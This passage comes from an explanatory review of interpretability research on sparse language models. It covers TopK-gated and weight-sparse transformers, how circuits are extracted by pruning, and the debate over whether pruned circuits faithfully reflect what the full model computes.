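The scores also do not show whether the network uses the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and, in many settings, got scores similar to those for trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which has the same lead author as *Sparse Transformer*, found a related problem. SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained SAEs on one test that used five SAE entries at a time.

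These results concern SAEs, whereas the sparse model's neurons are the units it computes with. But a randomly weighted layer with a TopK gate would also contain neurons that respond only to a narrow range of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues compared their model with trained dense models but not with an untrained sparse one, so it is unclear how much of the 0.866 comes from learning. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

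### Small circuits for single predictions

Ablation is a more direct test of whether the neurons matter. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it could reproduce the prediction. With all MLP neurons except 11 set to zero, the model kept about 95% of the original probability. Removing those 11 reduced the probability to about a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons barely changed it. The circuit includes neurons for the words "something" and "to", one for a hungry character, and others that promote verbs such as "eat".

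The researchers repeated this for 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts in total, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95% of the original probability, with a median size of 12. Some of these circuits were sufficient without being necessary. Three neurons could reproduce the prediction "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of its probability, so other neurons must be able to produce the same answer.

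All the prompts had a highly predictable next word. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out how the attention heads moved information between words. The researchers did not extract circuits from a dense model in the same way, so the median of 12 does not show how much the sparsity helped.

### The cost in width

Korznikov and colleagues summarised the losses of their models with the formula

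loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this, the width has to grow by a factor w where w^0.038 = 8^0.015, so w is about 2.3. The researchers conclude that moderate extra width can make up for strong sparsity.

However, the factor of 2.3 comes from comparing two sparse models. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model has M = 4, so it needs only one eighth of the MLP width. The formula gives roughly the same ratio if K is set to 1,024 for the dense model, as though all its neurons were active. Reducing K to 8 then requires about 6.8 times the width, and the nearest available factor was 8 because the widths tested were all powers of two.

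Even the smaller factor is uncertain, since the reported confidence intervals for the two exponents allow values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the predicted difference between K = 64 and K = 8 at this width. The formula also describes models of a single depth trained on very simple text, so it is weak evidence about the width a large model would need.

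Some of the additional computing is unavoidable because the layer must compute all 8,192 activations before the gate can choose the eight largest. Reading from 256 channels into that many neurons takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. Writing the result takes very few, since only eight neurons contribute. The dense layer of 1,024 neurons needs about 0.5 million multiplications for both steps, so the sparse layer needs about four times as many even if the hardware skips every zero. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models expand their width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computing. Those models save computing because their router, unlike the TopK gate, chooses experts before any of the experts' activations are computed.

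Very wide layers also have more dead neurons, which the researchers define as neurons active on fewer than one token in a million. At K = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead for M = 32 but 22.9% for M = 64, so doubling the number of neurons increased the number of live ones by only about 60%. This happened even though the researchers reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 training steps.

The resetting could be a problem for a model that has to store rare facts. Training reset any neuron that activated fewer than five times per million tokens. If a neuron responded only to a person whose name came up once in a million tokens, training would erase what it had learned. Children's stories contain little knowledge of this kind, and Korznikov and colleagues say their models are too small to represent world knowledge.

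### Compressing the sparse layer

The same researchers used the sparse model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They distilled its middle layer of 8,192 neurons into a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, training the dense layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The dense layer is as wide as those in the dense model of equal loss, and its normalised squared error was 7.8%.

They then measured which neurons in the two layers were active together. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for the same share for a dense one. These numbers are consistent, because 8,192 sparse neurons with about 20 connections each, divided among 1,024 dense neurons, give about 160 connections per dense neuron.

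One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after the word "own" and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weight vectors were also similar to a weighted average of those of the sparse neurons they combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

The result shows that a narrow dense layer can closely imitate a wide sparse one by mixing its features, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary dense models, which learn from text instead of copying a sparse layer and might arrive at a different solution.

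### Sparse activity on web text

Some evidence comes from larger models and more varied text. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models with up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied a TopK gate to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values. This restricts the model more than a gate inside the MLP would, because it limits everything that one layer passes to the next. They introduced the gate gradually over the first fifth of training, which made the models learn better.

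Individual units in the gated layers responded to a narrower range of tokens than units in a dense model, and increasing the activation of a unit associated with work steered the model towards writing about work. But the range of tokens is only a rough guide to how easy a unit is to interpret, since a unit that detected sarcasm might respond to thousands of different tokens and still have one meaning.

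In some of Takahashi and colleagues' results, the gate lowered performance substantially, although they describe the drop as modest. In the widest 24-layer models, it raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 9.33 to 11.63. A dense model of the same width with only eight layers did better, at 11.22. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. The gated and dense models scored about the same on some other tests, but on at least one of these, Winogrande, both were close to guessing.

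Widening the gated model made up for its higher perplexity but not for its lower ARC-Easy score. With 2,048 channels, it had about the same perplexity as a dense model with 1,024 (11.63 against 11.76), but it answered 33% of the ARC-Easy science questions correctly, compared with 56% for the dense model. The gated model may have lost factual knowledge. It also did worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 22 against 16, so it may instead have been worse at handling any text unlike its training data.

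## Setting most weights to zero

With a TopK gate, each neuron still reads from and writes to every residual channel, which comes to 512 weights per neuron in the main sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead set most of the weights to zero, in a November 2025 paper listed in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this as training a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

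Fewer connections should also produce cleaner concepts. A neuron that can read from only a few channels can't combine evidence scattered across hundreds of them. Training should therefore favor representing each concept in a small number of channels, using no more neurons than necessary.

### Choosing connections during training

The models are similar to GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. They trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models. About 10 billion of these tokens came from deliberately simple, repetitive programs, and the rest were closer to ordinary code. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens.

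Training starts with a dense network. At each step, AdamW, a standard optimisation method, adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction error. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its eight weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and five values closer to zero, the procedure keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. The number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models) and then stays constant. Every matrix ends up with the same fraction of nonzero weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

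A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training still computes its gradient and AdamW keeps a running average of those gradients. If a connection would consistently reduce the error, its update can be large enough for it to replace the smallest nonzero weight. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as their strengths, whereas Jermyn and colleagues chose connections at random and kept them fixed. Gao and colleagues think their own method could be improved to explore possible connections more efficiently.

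Moving gradually from dense to sparse helps only if the learning rate rises as connections disappear. The researchers multiply the usual rate by 1/√L0, so a thousandfold drop in L0 raises it about 32-fold. They also try to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, since a neuron without connections is useless. This rule slightly worsened the loss and did not prevent many neurons from dying.

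The weight-sparse models use RMSNorm, which only rescales, so a channel at zero stays at zero. A LayerNorm, as in the SoLU models, would turn zeros into nonzero values. The rule that leaves a quarter of the activations nonzero applies wherever the model reads, writes or computes something. Some activation sparsity improved the combination of loss and readability, but too much made it worse.

### A dense table for pairs of tokens

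One part of the model is deliberately dense. Some predictions depend mostly on the last token. For example, an opening bracket nearly always follows `range` in Python, whatever the rest of the program does. Memorising how often each token follows each other token would use up many of the few nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues therefore add a bigram table, B, with one trainable number for every ordered pair of tokens. If the last token is t, the score for the next token v is

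score(v) = network's score for v + B[t, v]

The table lowers the loss and leaves the attention and MLP weights free for other computations. It is easy to interpret even though it is dense, because each entry only raises or lowers the score of a particular next token given a particular current token.

With 2,048 tokens, the lookup table has about 4.2 million entries. Several of the models that Gao and colleagues compare have fewer nonzero weights than that, the sparsest only 0.9 million, so their L0 counts evidently exclude the table.

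This shows that a large store of learned statistics, and so perhaps of world knowledge, can stay readable if each entry is simple to look up. But a bigram table looks up entries by the last token alone, so it could not supply the capital of a country named ten words earlier. Even with one token of context, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 2.5 billion entries.

### Finding the circuit for a task

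To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 Python tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must choose `.add` or `+=` depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. Other tasks require it to tell a `for` loop from a `while` loop or a list from a dictionary. The answer usually depends on the syntax of the preceding code, so the tasks require little stored knowledge.

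For each task, the researchers look for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. They give every node an adjustable number τ, which works as a switch:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·x̄, where m = 1 if τ > 0 and m = 0 otherwise

Here x is the node's normal activation and x̄ is its average over the pretraining data, so switching a node off amounts to mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the switches to minimise

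task loss + c × number of nodes kept

The constant c sets the penalty for keeping a node. The value of m jumps from 0 to 1, so most small changes in τ have no effect and provide no gradient. The researchers instead use the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve, which is inexact but usually good enough to guide training.

They then search for the number of nodes at which the loss is exactly 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's final scores, because pruned models tend to be over- or underconfident. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general. Pruning is sensitive to its settings, so they tune it with 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

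The same switches apply to every prompt and token position, so the resulting circuit has to work for the whole task. It also includes attention channels. Korznikov and colleagues left these out, and each of their circuits explained only a single prediction.

Mean ablation is a harder test than activation patching, a common alternative that replaces a node's value with its value on a contrasting prompt. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never disturbs the nodes that carry the name, and a circuit without them can still pass. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with patching, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

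At any given task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. This figure is a geometric mean over the tasks, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. Allowing more edges made the circuits as accurate as desired.

Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. In a dense model, every channel that a circuit keeps has an edge to every neuron it keeps in the next MLP. A circuit with 40 channels feeding 40 neurons therefore has 1,600 of these edges, compared with only 100 in a model where one in 16 of the possible connections exists. The sixteenfold gap means that there are far fewer connections to explain, but it doesn't show that the sparse model uses a sixteenth as many units.

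When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. However, Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results and argues that the pruned circuits may still misrepresent what the full model computes.

### Closing a string

A small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day of work on each, partly to remove unnecessary nodes that the pruning had left in.

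The simplest circuit closes strings. Given `print("Circuit sparsity`, the model has to produce `")` and not `')`. An opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token in this vocabulary, so the model has to carry the type of quotation mark from that token to the end of the string, several tokens later.

The embedding of `("` activates one residual channel, and the embedding of `('` activates another. In the first MLP layer, one neuron reads the double-quote channel and a second neuron reads the single-quote channel. Both neurons write to the same two new channels. One of these works as a quote detector, because both neurons make it positive. The other records the type of quote, because the double-quote neuron makes it positive and the single-quote neuron makes it negative.

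An attention head in layer 10 then moves the quote type to the end of the string. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the opening quote scores highest. For example, if it scored 6 higher than each of 20 other tokens, it would receive e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. The head copies the quote-type value from the opening quote, and the sign of the head's output determines which closing token the model predicts.

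The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two edges lead into the neurons and four lead out of them. One edge connects the quote detector to the key, another connects the quote type to the value, and the last one carries the head's output back to the residual stream.

To test whether the query stays constant on other text, the researchers fixed it at a single value across the pretraining data, and the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant reproduces most of what the query contributes. They also checked the channel that receives the head's output. Over the pretraining data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as a good example, and say that some other nodes are less clean.

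The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges, of which the task uses 9. The rest serve other purposes or do very little. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds that the double-quote neuron has four nonzero input weights, only one of which belongs to this circuit. Because there are so few connections to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without starting from the task.

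### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that it does this by averaging.

The embedding of `[` activates three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 combines into a detector for opening brackets. The head's query is close to zero, so it pays equal attention to every token so far. Its output is therefore proportional to

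number of opening brackets / number of tokens

The model uses this average to measure nesting depth. In a 10-token prompt, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2.

A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer, using the depth as its query. It also has an attention sink, a constant term in the softmax that absorbs attention when all the scores are low. If ten tokens each have a score of s and the sink has a score of 10, the tokens' share of the attention is 10eˢ/(10eˢ + e¹⁰), which is about 6% for s = 5 and 91% for s = 10. Doubling the depth signal can thus switch the head from almost inactive to almost fully active, and when it is active it promotes `]]`.

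Averaging brackets is a flawed way to measure depth, and the researchers used this flaw to predict the model's mistakes. If the cut-off in the 10-token example were 0.12, a five-token comment ending in a stray `[` would raise the average for a flat list to 2/15, or about 0.13, and the model would wrongly produce `]]`. When the researchers placed a comment with an unmatched bracket before a flat list, the model made this error.

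Long lists should cause the opposite mistake, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, less than in the short flat list. Gao and colleagues tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth signal faded, the probability of `]]` fell, and the model eventually preferred `]`. These tests used the whole model, not only the pruned circuit, so they are good evidence that the averaging explanation describes something real.

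Gao and colleagues found that long lists also cause this error in dense models of similar capability, so it is not specific to sparse wiring. Dense models may be using a similar average, but other ways of tracking depth could also become less reliable over long distances. The researchers do not report whether stray brackets cause errors in dense models too. They found that mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models, with a correlation comparable to that between two dense models trained from different random starting points.

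This circuit is much harder to isolate than the one for strings. The simplified version has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified version also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges between them. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

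They left those parts out because they seem to repeat or amplify work done elsewhere, and rescaled two activations to compensate. Since rescaling can hide superposition, they tested one case, in which attention in layer 3 adds to the depth signal from layer 2. Deleting the addition raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. By this measure, more than 80% of the addition is redundant.

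A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. When the program assigns `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again later, a head in layer 6 attends to the position marked with that name and copies the type from there. The explanation is only partial, but the circuit shows how a sparse model can retrieve something by name without a dedicated neuron for each variable. However, it retrieves information from the prompt rather than a fact stored in the weights.

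| Task | Main components | Edges touching them | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Counting brackets | 6, after simplification | 283 | 47 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The circuits come from two different models, so the comparison reflects more than the difficulty of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the documentation for the released code, the string-closing model has 118 million weights, including the zeros, and was trained with a somewhat older method. The model used for the other two tasks has 475 million.

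### The frontier between capability and readability

Gao and colleagues trained models with different numbers of total and nonzero weights and compared their pretraining loss with the average size of their circuits. If the total stays the same, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss.

Making the model wider improves the trade-off. With L0 held constant, larger models had both lower loss and smaller circuits. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. If the number of actual connections stays the same, each neuron has about half as many, which makes it easier to interpret.

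The loss can fall while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, because the position of each one also carries information. The toy layer introduced earlier, with 16 nonzero weights among 64 positions, can be wired in about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways, so its wiring can encode up to 49 bits. Spreading the same 16 weights over 256 positions raises this to 83 bits. Specifying the positions takes on the order of L0 · log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. In a model with 0.9 million nonzero weights, the positions can encode about 5 bits per nonzero weight if the total is 10 million and nearly 12 if it is 1 billion.

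In principle, then, a very wide sparse model could hold much more than you would expect from its number of nonzero weights. But the calculation counts distinguishable wirings, not how much knowledge training actually stores in them. The researchers measured only the loss on code, which would fall with better handling of syntax as well as with better recall.

Gao and colleagues' frontier covers only models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. The average circuits had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, so the hand-drawn string circuit, with 9, is unusually small. The generated code may also make the models look more capable than they are. Losses on the chart run from about 0.9 to 1.3, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports a loss of 2.34 for a released model on CodeParrot, a public collection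 of Python code. That model may not be on the chart, so the gap is only a rough indication.

Longer training did not improve the frontier. It lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is a concern for anyone hoping to build a readable model that also stores world knowledge, because learning rare facts requires training on a lot of text.

### What remains hard to read

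Circuits cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* instead tries to explain when individual MLP weights matter. It sets a weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions to identify such tokens, for example by checking for the words `import` and `from`.

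To score a function, they restored the weight only at the positions it selected. To count as good, a function had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance this way, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The function also could select at most half of all positions and had to keep working on ten new samples of text.

About 15% of the nonzero weights tested in the model from Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Those two models learned from very different text, so a fairer comparison uses a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In that comparison, 9.6% of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

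The method may miss some weights with a simple role. One weight makes the model less likely to produce a closing quote while a string is still open. Functions that used only the current token failed completely, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When the functions could also use the eight preceding tokens, the best one scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A weight that responded to a person or an event could have an equally clear role that no short test on nearby tokens would capture. Even a successful function describes when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

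The circuits are not entirely monosemantic either. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also took part in other tasks, though less than in dense models. They suggest that wider models might fix this, but that a small amount of superposition may always be advantageous.

Nodes are also harder to explain when their strength carries meaning. If a node is only ever on or off, it is enough to explain when it is on. But the bracket circuit has a node with three levels, for no list, a flat list and a nested list, and some attention keys grow steadily through the text so that recent tokens receive more attention. To find out how common this is, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured the task loss. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but wider models with the same L0 tended to tolerate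 the change better. Increasing L0 also helped, but it made the circuits larger.

The largest obstacle is scale. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026. Weight-sparse models also need far more compute than equally capable dense ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

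Gao and colleagues said when they announced the work that a long-term goal was a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 12,000 times as many as the 14.8 million nonzero ones in the least sparse models on the frontier. This ratio is a rough guide, since a sparse model might need more or fewer nonzero weights to match GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say people may need automated tools to understand them. They also say that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

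## Do the small circuits show what the model really computes?

The circuits that Gao and colleagues extracted are small and readable, but their pruning procedure optimizes only for low task loss and few nodes. A circuit could therefore do the task well and be easy to follow, yet use a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori looked for such circuits in two-layer models he had trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. One model was dense, with 128 residual channels. The other three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. He followed the original pruning procedure closely, except that he set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

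The models had three tasks. In the first, they continued prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, the prompt contained two names and the pronoun had to match the first name, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the third, they chose between a question mark and a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. At a given loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one, a node detected whether the first name was female and, if so, made "him" less likely.

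### Mechanisms that appear only after pruning

Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this, since "when rita went to the woods, when" is not English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of over 95% for the nonsense answer. The ordinary task needs only about 10 nodes, so pruning does at least find real behaviour more easily than invented behaviour.

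Pruning can produce the nonsense circuit because it has so many sets of nodes to choose from. In a model with 10,000 nodes, the choice of which 30 to keep can encode about 290 bits, while sorting the task's ten names by gender takes only ten bits. The model must already represent gender to predict ordinary pronouns, so the nonsense circuit probably connects a real feature to the wrong outputs.

Even on sensible tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the full model. In the first task, an attention head in the full model attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are active almost exclusively on names. Freezing nodes at their averages would not rule out this shortcut, because a head with constant queries and keys also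 gives every token the same score.

Pruning changed what some nodes represent. In the two-name task, one node in the pruned circuit indicates the gender of the first name when the model reaches the end of the prompt. In the full model, the node's activation at that point does not depend on the first name. This can happen when one source adds the gender signal to the node and another subtracts it, so the signal appears only after pruning removes one of them. Another node separates questions from statements only after pruning. A third node changes less. Its activation is positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit, so it is higher for male names in both.

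Drori also tested whether circuits keep working on slightly different prompts. In the two-name task, he pruned only on prompts whose names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the full model gives the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% on the opposite-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name.

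He pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they were using the wrong rule. The full model's drop from 89% to 81% may mean that it also uses the second name somewhat. In that case, pruning exaggerated a minor mechanism rather than creating a new one, but the circuit is still a poor guide to the model's behaviour. More varied prompts would have prevented the mistake, but a researcher would have to know which shortcut to guard against. The bracket-counting circuit did better on a similar test, correctly predicting two kinds of error in the unpruned model.

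### How normalisation can hide missing nodes

A layer normalisation just before the output makes it easier for a pruned model to succeed with very few nodes. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, and pruning makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains is scaled up more than in the full model.

For example, suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, and unrelated activity has a size of 20. After division by the overall size, the signal for the right answer is about 0.10. Now suppose pruning keeps two of the 20 nodes, for a total of 0.2, and reduces unrelated activity to a size of 0.5. The signal rises to about 0.37, nearly four times its original strength, even though 90% of the nodes that produced it are gone.

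Drori prevented this rescaling by running the full model first and using its divisors in the pruned one. In the example, the two remaining nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.01. His circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on same-gender prompts with 3,072 channels but worse with 1,024. He had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so luck may explain part of the difference. Fixing the divisors this way would not prevent all rescaling in the original procedure, because Gao and colleagues also adjust the scale of the circuit's final scores after pruning.

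### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says his results reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A weight-sparse model could be easy to understand even if this pruning method is an unreliable way to find its circuits.

His results may also exaggerate the problem in the original circuits. He thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Another researcher commented on his post that in their own experiments mean ablation had generally produced smaller circuits, not larger ones, so the difference evidently depends on the models or the tasks.

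He also tested faithfulness more directly by ablating nodes one at a time in the full model and checking how many of the 20 most important were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs, and he suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would. It is unclear whether a good explanation has to include them.

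The 16-fold difference in size between dense and sparse circuits is also less certain now. Both sets of circuits came from the same procedure, so the difference could remain under a stricter one. But a stricter procedure might enlarge the sparse circuits more than the dense ones. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method designed for faithfulness.

### The defence of mean ablation

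Gao and colleagues had already compared their tests with a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. In their summary, it has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training data should not affect performance.

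Their circuits do not fully meet either requirement. Forcing every node to take one of two values was a test of the first requirement, and it worked for only some tasks. They found the second requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, possibly in part because random replacements add noise and averages do not. If 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add independent noise of size 0.01 to an output, the total noise is about 0.32.

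They still argue that using averages loses little. Setting many nodes to their averages can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, but they expect this to harm performance far more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation should make circuits look worse than they are. They rely on their necessity test to catch cases where the model depends on the variation they removed.

Pruning searches for combinations of ablated nodes that help, however rare they are, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them. This weakens the argument about unnatural states, which would be convincing if the ablated nodes were chosen at random. The necessity test is separate evidence that the full model needs the circuit's nodes for the task, but it doesn't show that the nodes have the same role in both. Several of Drori's examples failed on this point.

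### Random and adversarial ablation

A researcher who works on decomposing models' weights commented on Drori's post that pruned circuits in that work show similar problems. In a large network, a search can produce almost any result with very few nodes by removing nodes that matter but normally cancel each other out. The commenter's solution is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once, because a faithful circuit should work whether the other nodes are on or off.

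Let C be the circuit, R a set of other nodes left on, and L the task loss. The three tests are then:

ordinary: L(C)

stochastic: average of L(C + R) over random choices of R

adversarial: the largest L(C + R) over all choices of R

A hypothetical model has three nodes that affect the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one. Node X adds 4, Y subtracts 4 and Z adds 3. The full model's relative score is 3, which gives a loss of 0.049. The target is a loss of at most 0.15.

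| Nodes left on outside the circuit | Loss when the circuit is X | Loss when the circuit is X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Y | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| Z | 0.001 | – |
| Y and Z | 0.049 | – |

Ordinary pruning would accept X alone. But when Y is on and Z is off, X and Y cancel and the model does no better than chance. Across the four on/off combinations of Y and Z, X has an average loss of 0.19 and a maximum of 0.69, so it fails both of the other tests. Adding Z fixes this, because X and Z together work with or without Y.

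Random choices can miss a harmful combination in a large model. If the circuit fails only when 20 particular nodes are all on, and each node is on half the time, about one random choice in a million will reveal the problem. An adversary instead adjusts its choice of nodes to make the loss as high as possible. But it can be too strong, because it might break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in a particular prompt. The commenter therefore makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts.

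*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used random ablations to split a dense model's weights into simple components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method, which uses adversarial ablations, to a four-layer dense model with 67 million weights. The newer method is meant to find components such that, on any input, every subset containing the important ones is enough to reproduce the model's output. In a post with the same title, the researchers say that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the nodes that really matter, and that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. Their experiments used a dense model, so they do not show how many of a weight-sparse model's circuits would pass a test with adversarial ablations.

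### Later work on circuits

Choosing an ablation is a problem for other models too, not just sparse ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already warned in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that measured faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Mean ablation is still common. Yan, Huang and colleagues compare several methods, including weight-sparse training, in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), and they use mean ablation for their main results. They repeat the evaluation with zero ablation for only one matrix in GPT-2.

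In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to choose the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The models have about 416 million weights, of which up to 90% are zero, so even the sparsest is far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models. Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections in circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one, and found that the overlap was low and sometimes close to random.

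The overlap looked much higher among the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule. A fixed rule can select the same heads in both models even when nothing distinguishes them from the others. The overlap matters because Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share similar circuits, so that studying one would help explain the other. Low overlap does not rule this out, since the same algorithm could run on different components.

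Sheng and Fu also found evidence that extracted circuits contain real information about the model. Some proofs used a single rule, such as combining proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q", while others combined several rules. Sheng and Fu identified components that appeared in a circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs but left accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact.

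Sparse weights do not guarantee small circuits either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers grew when weights were removed after training.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid both circuit pruning and hand-picked tasks in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They ablate only one weight at a time, so they can't create a mechanism by finding a lucky combination of ablations.

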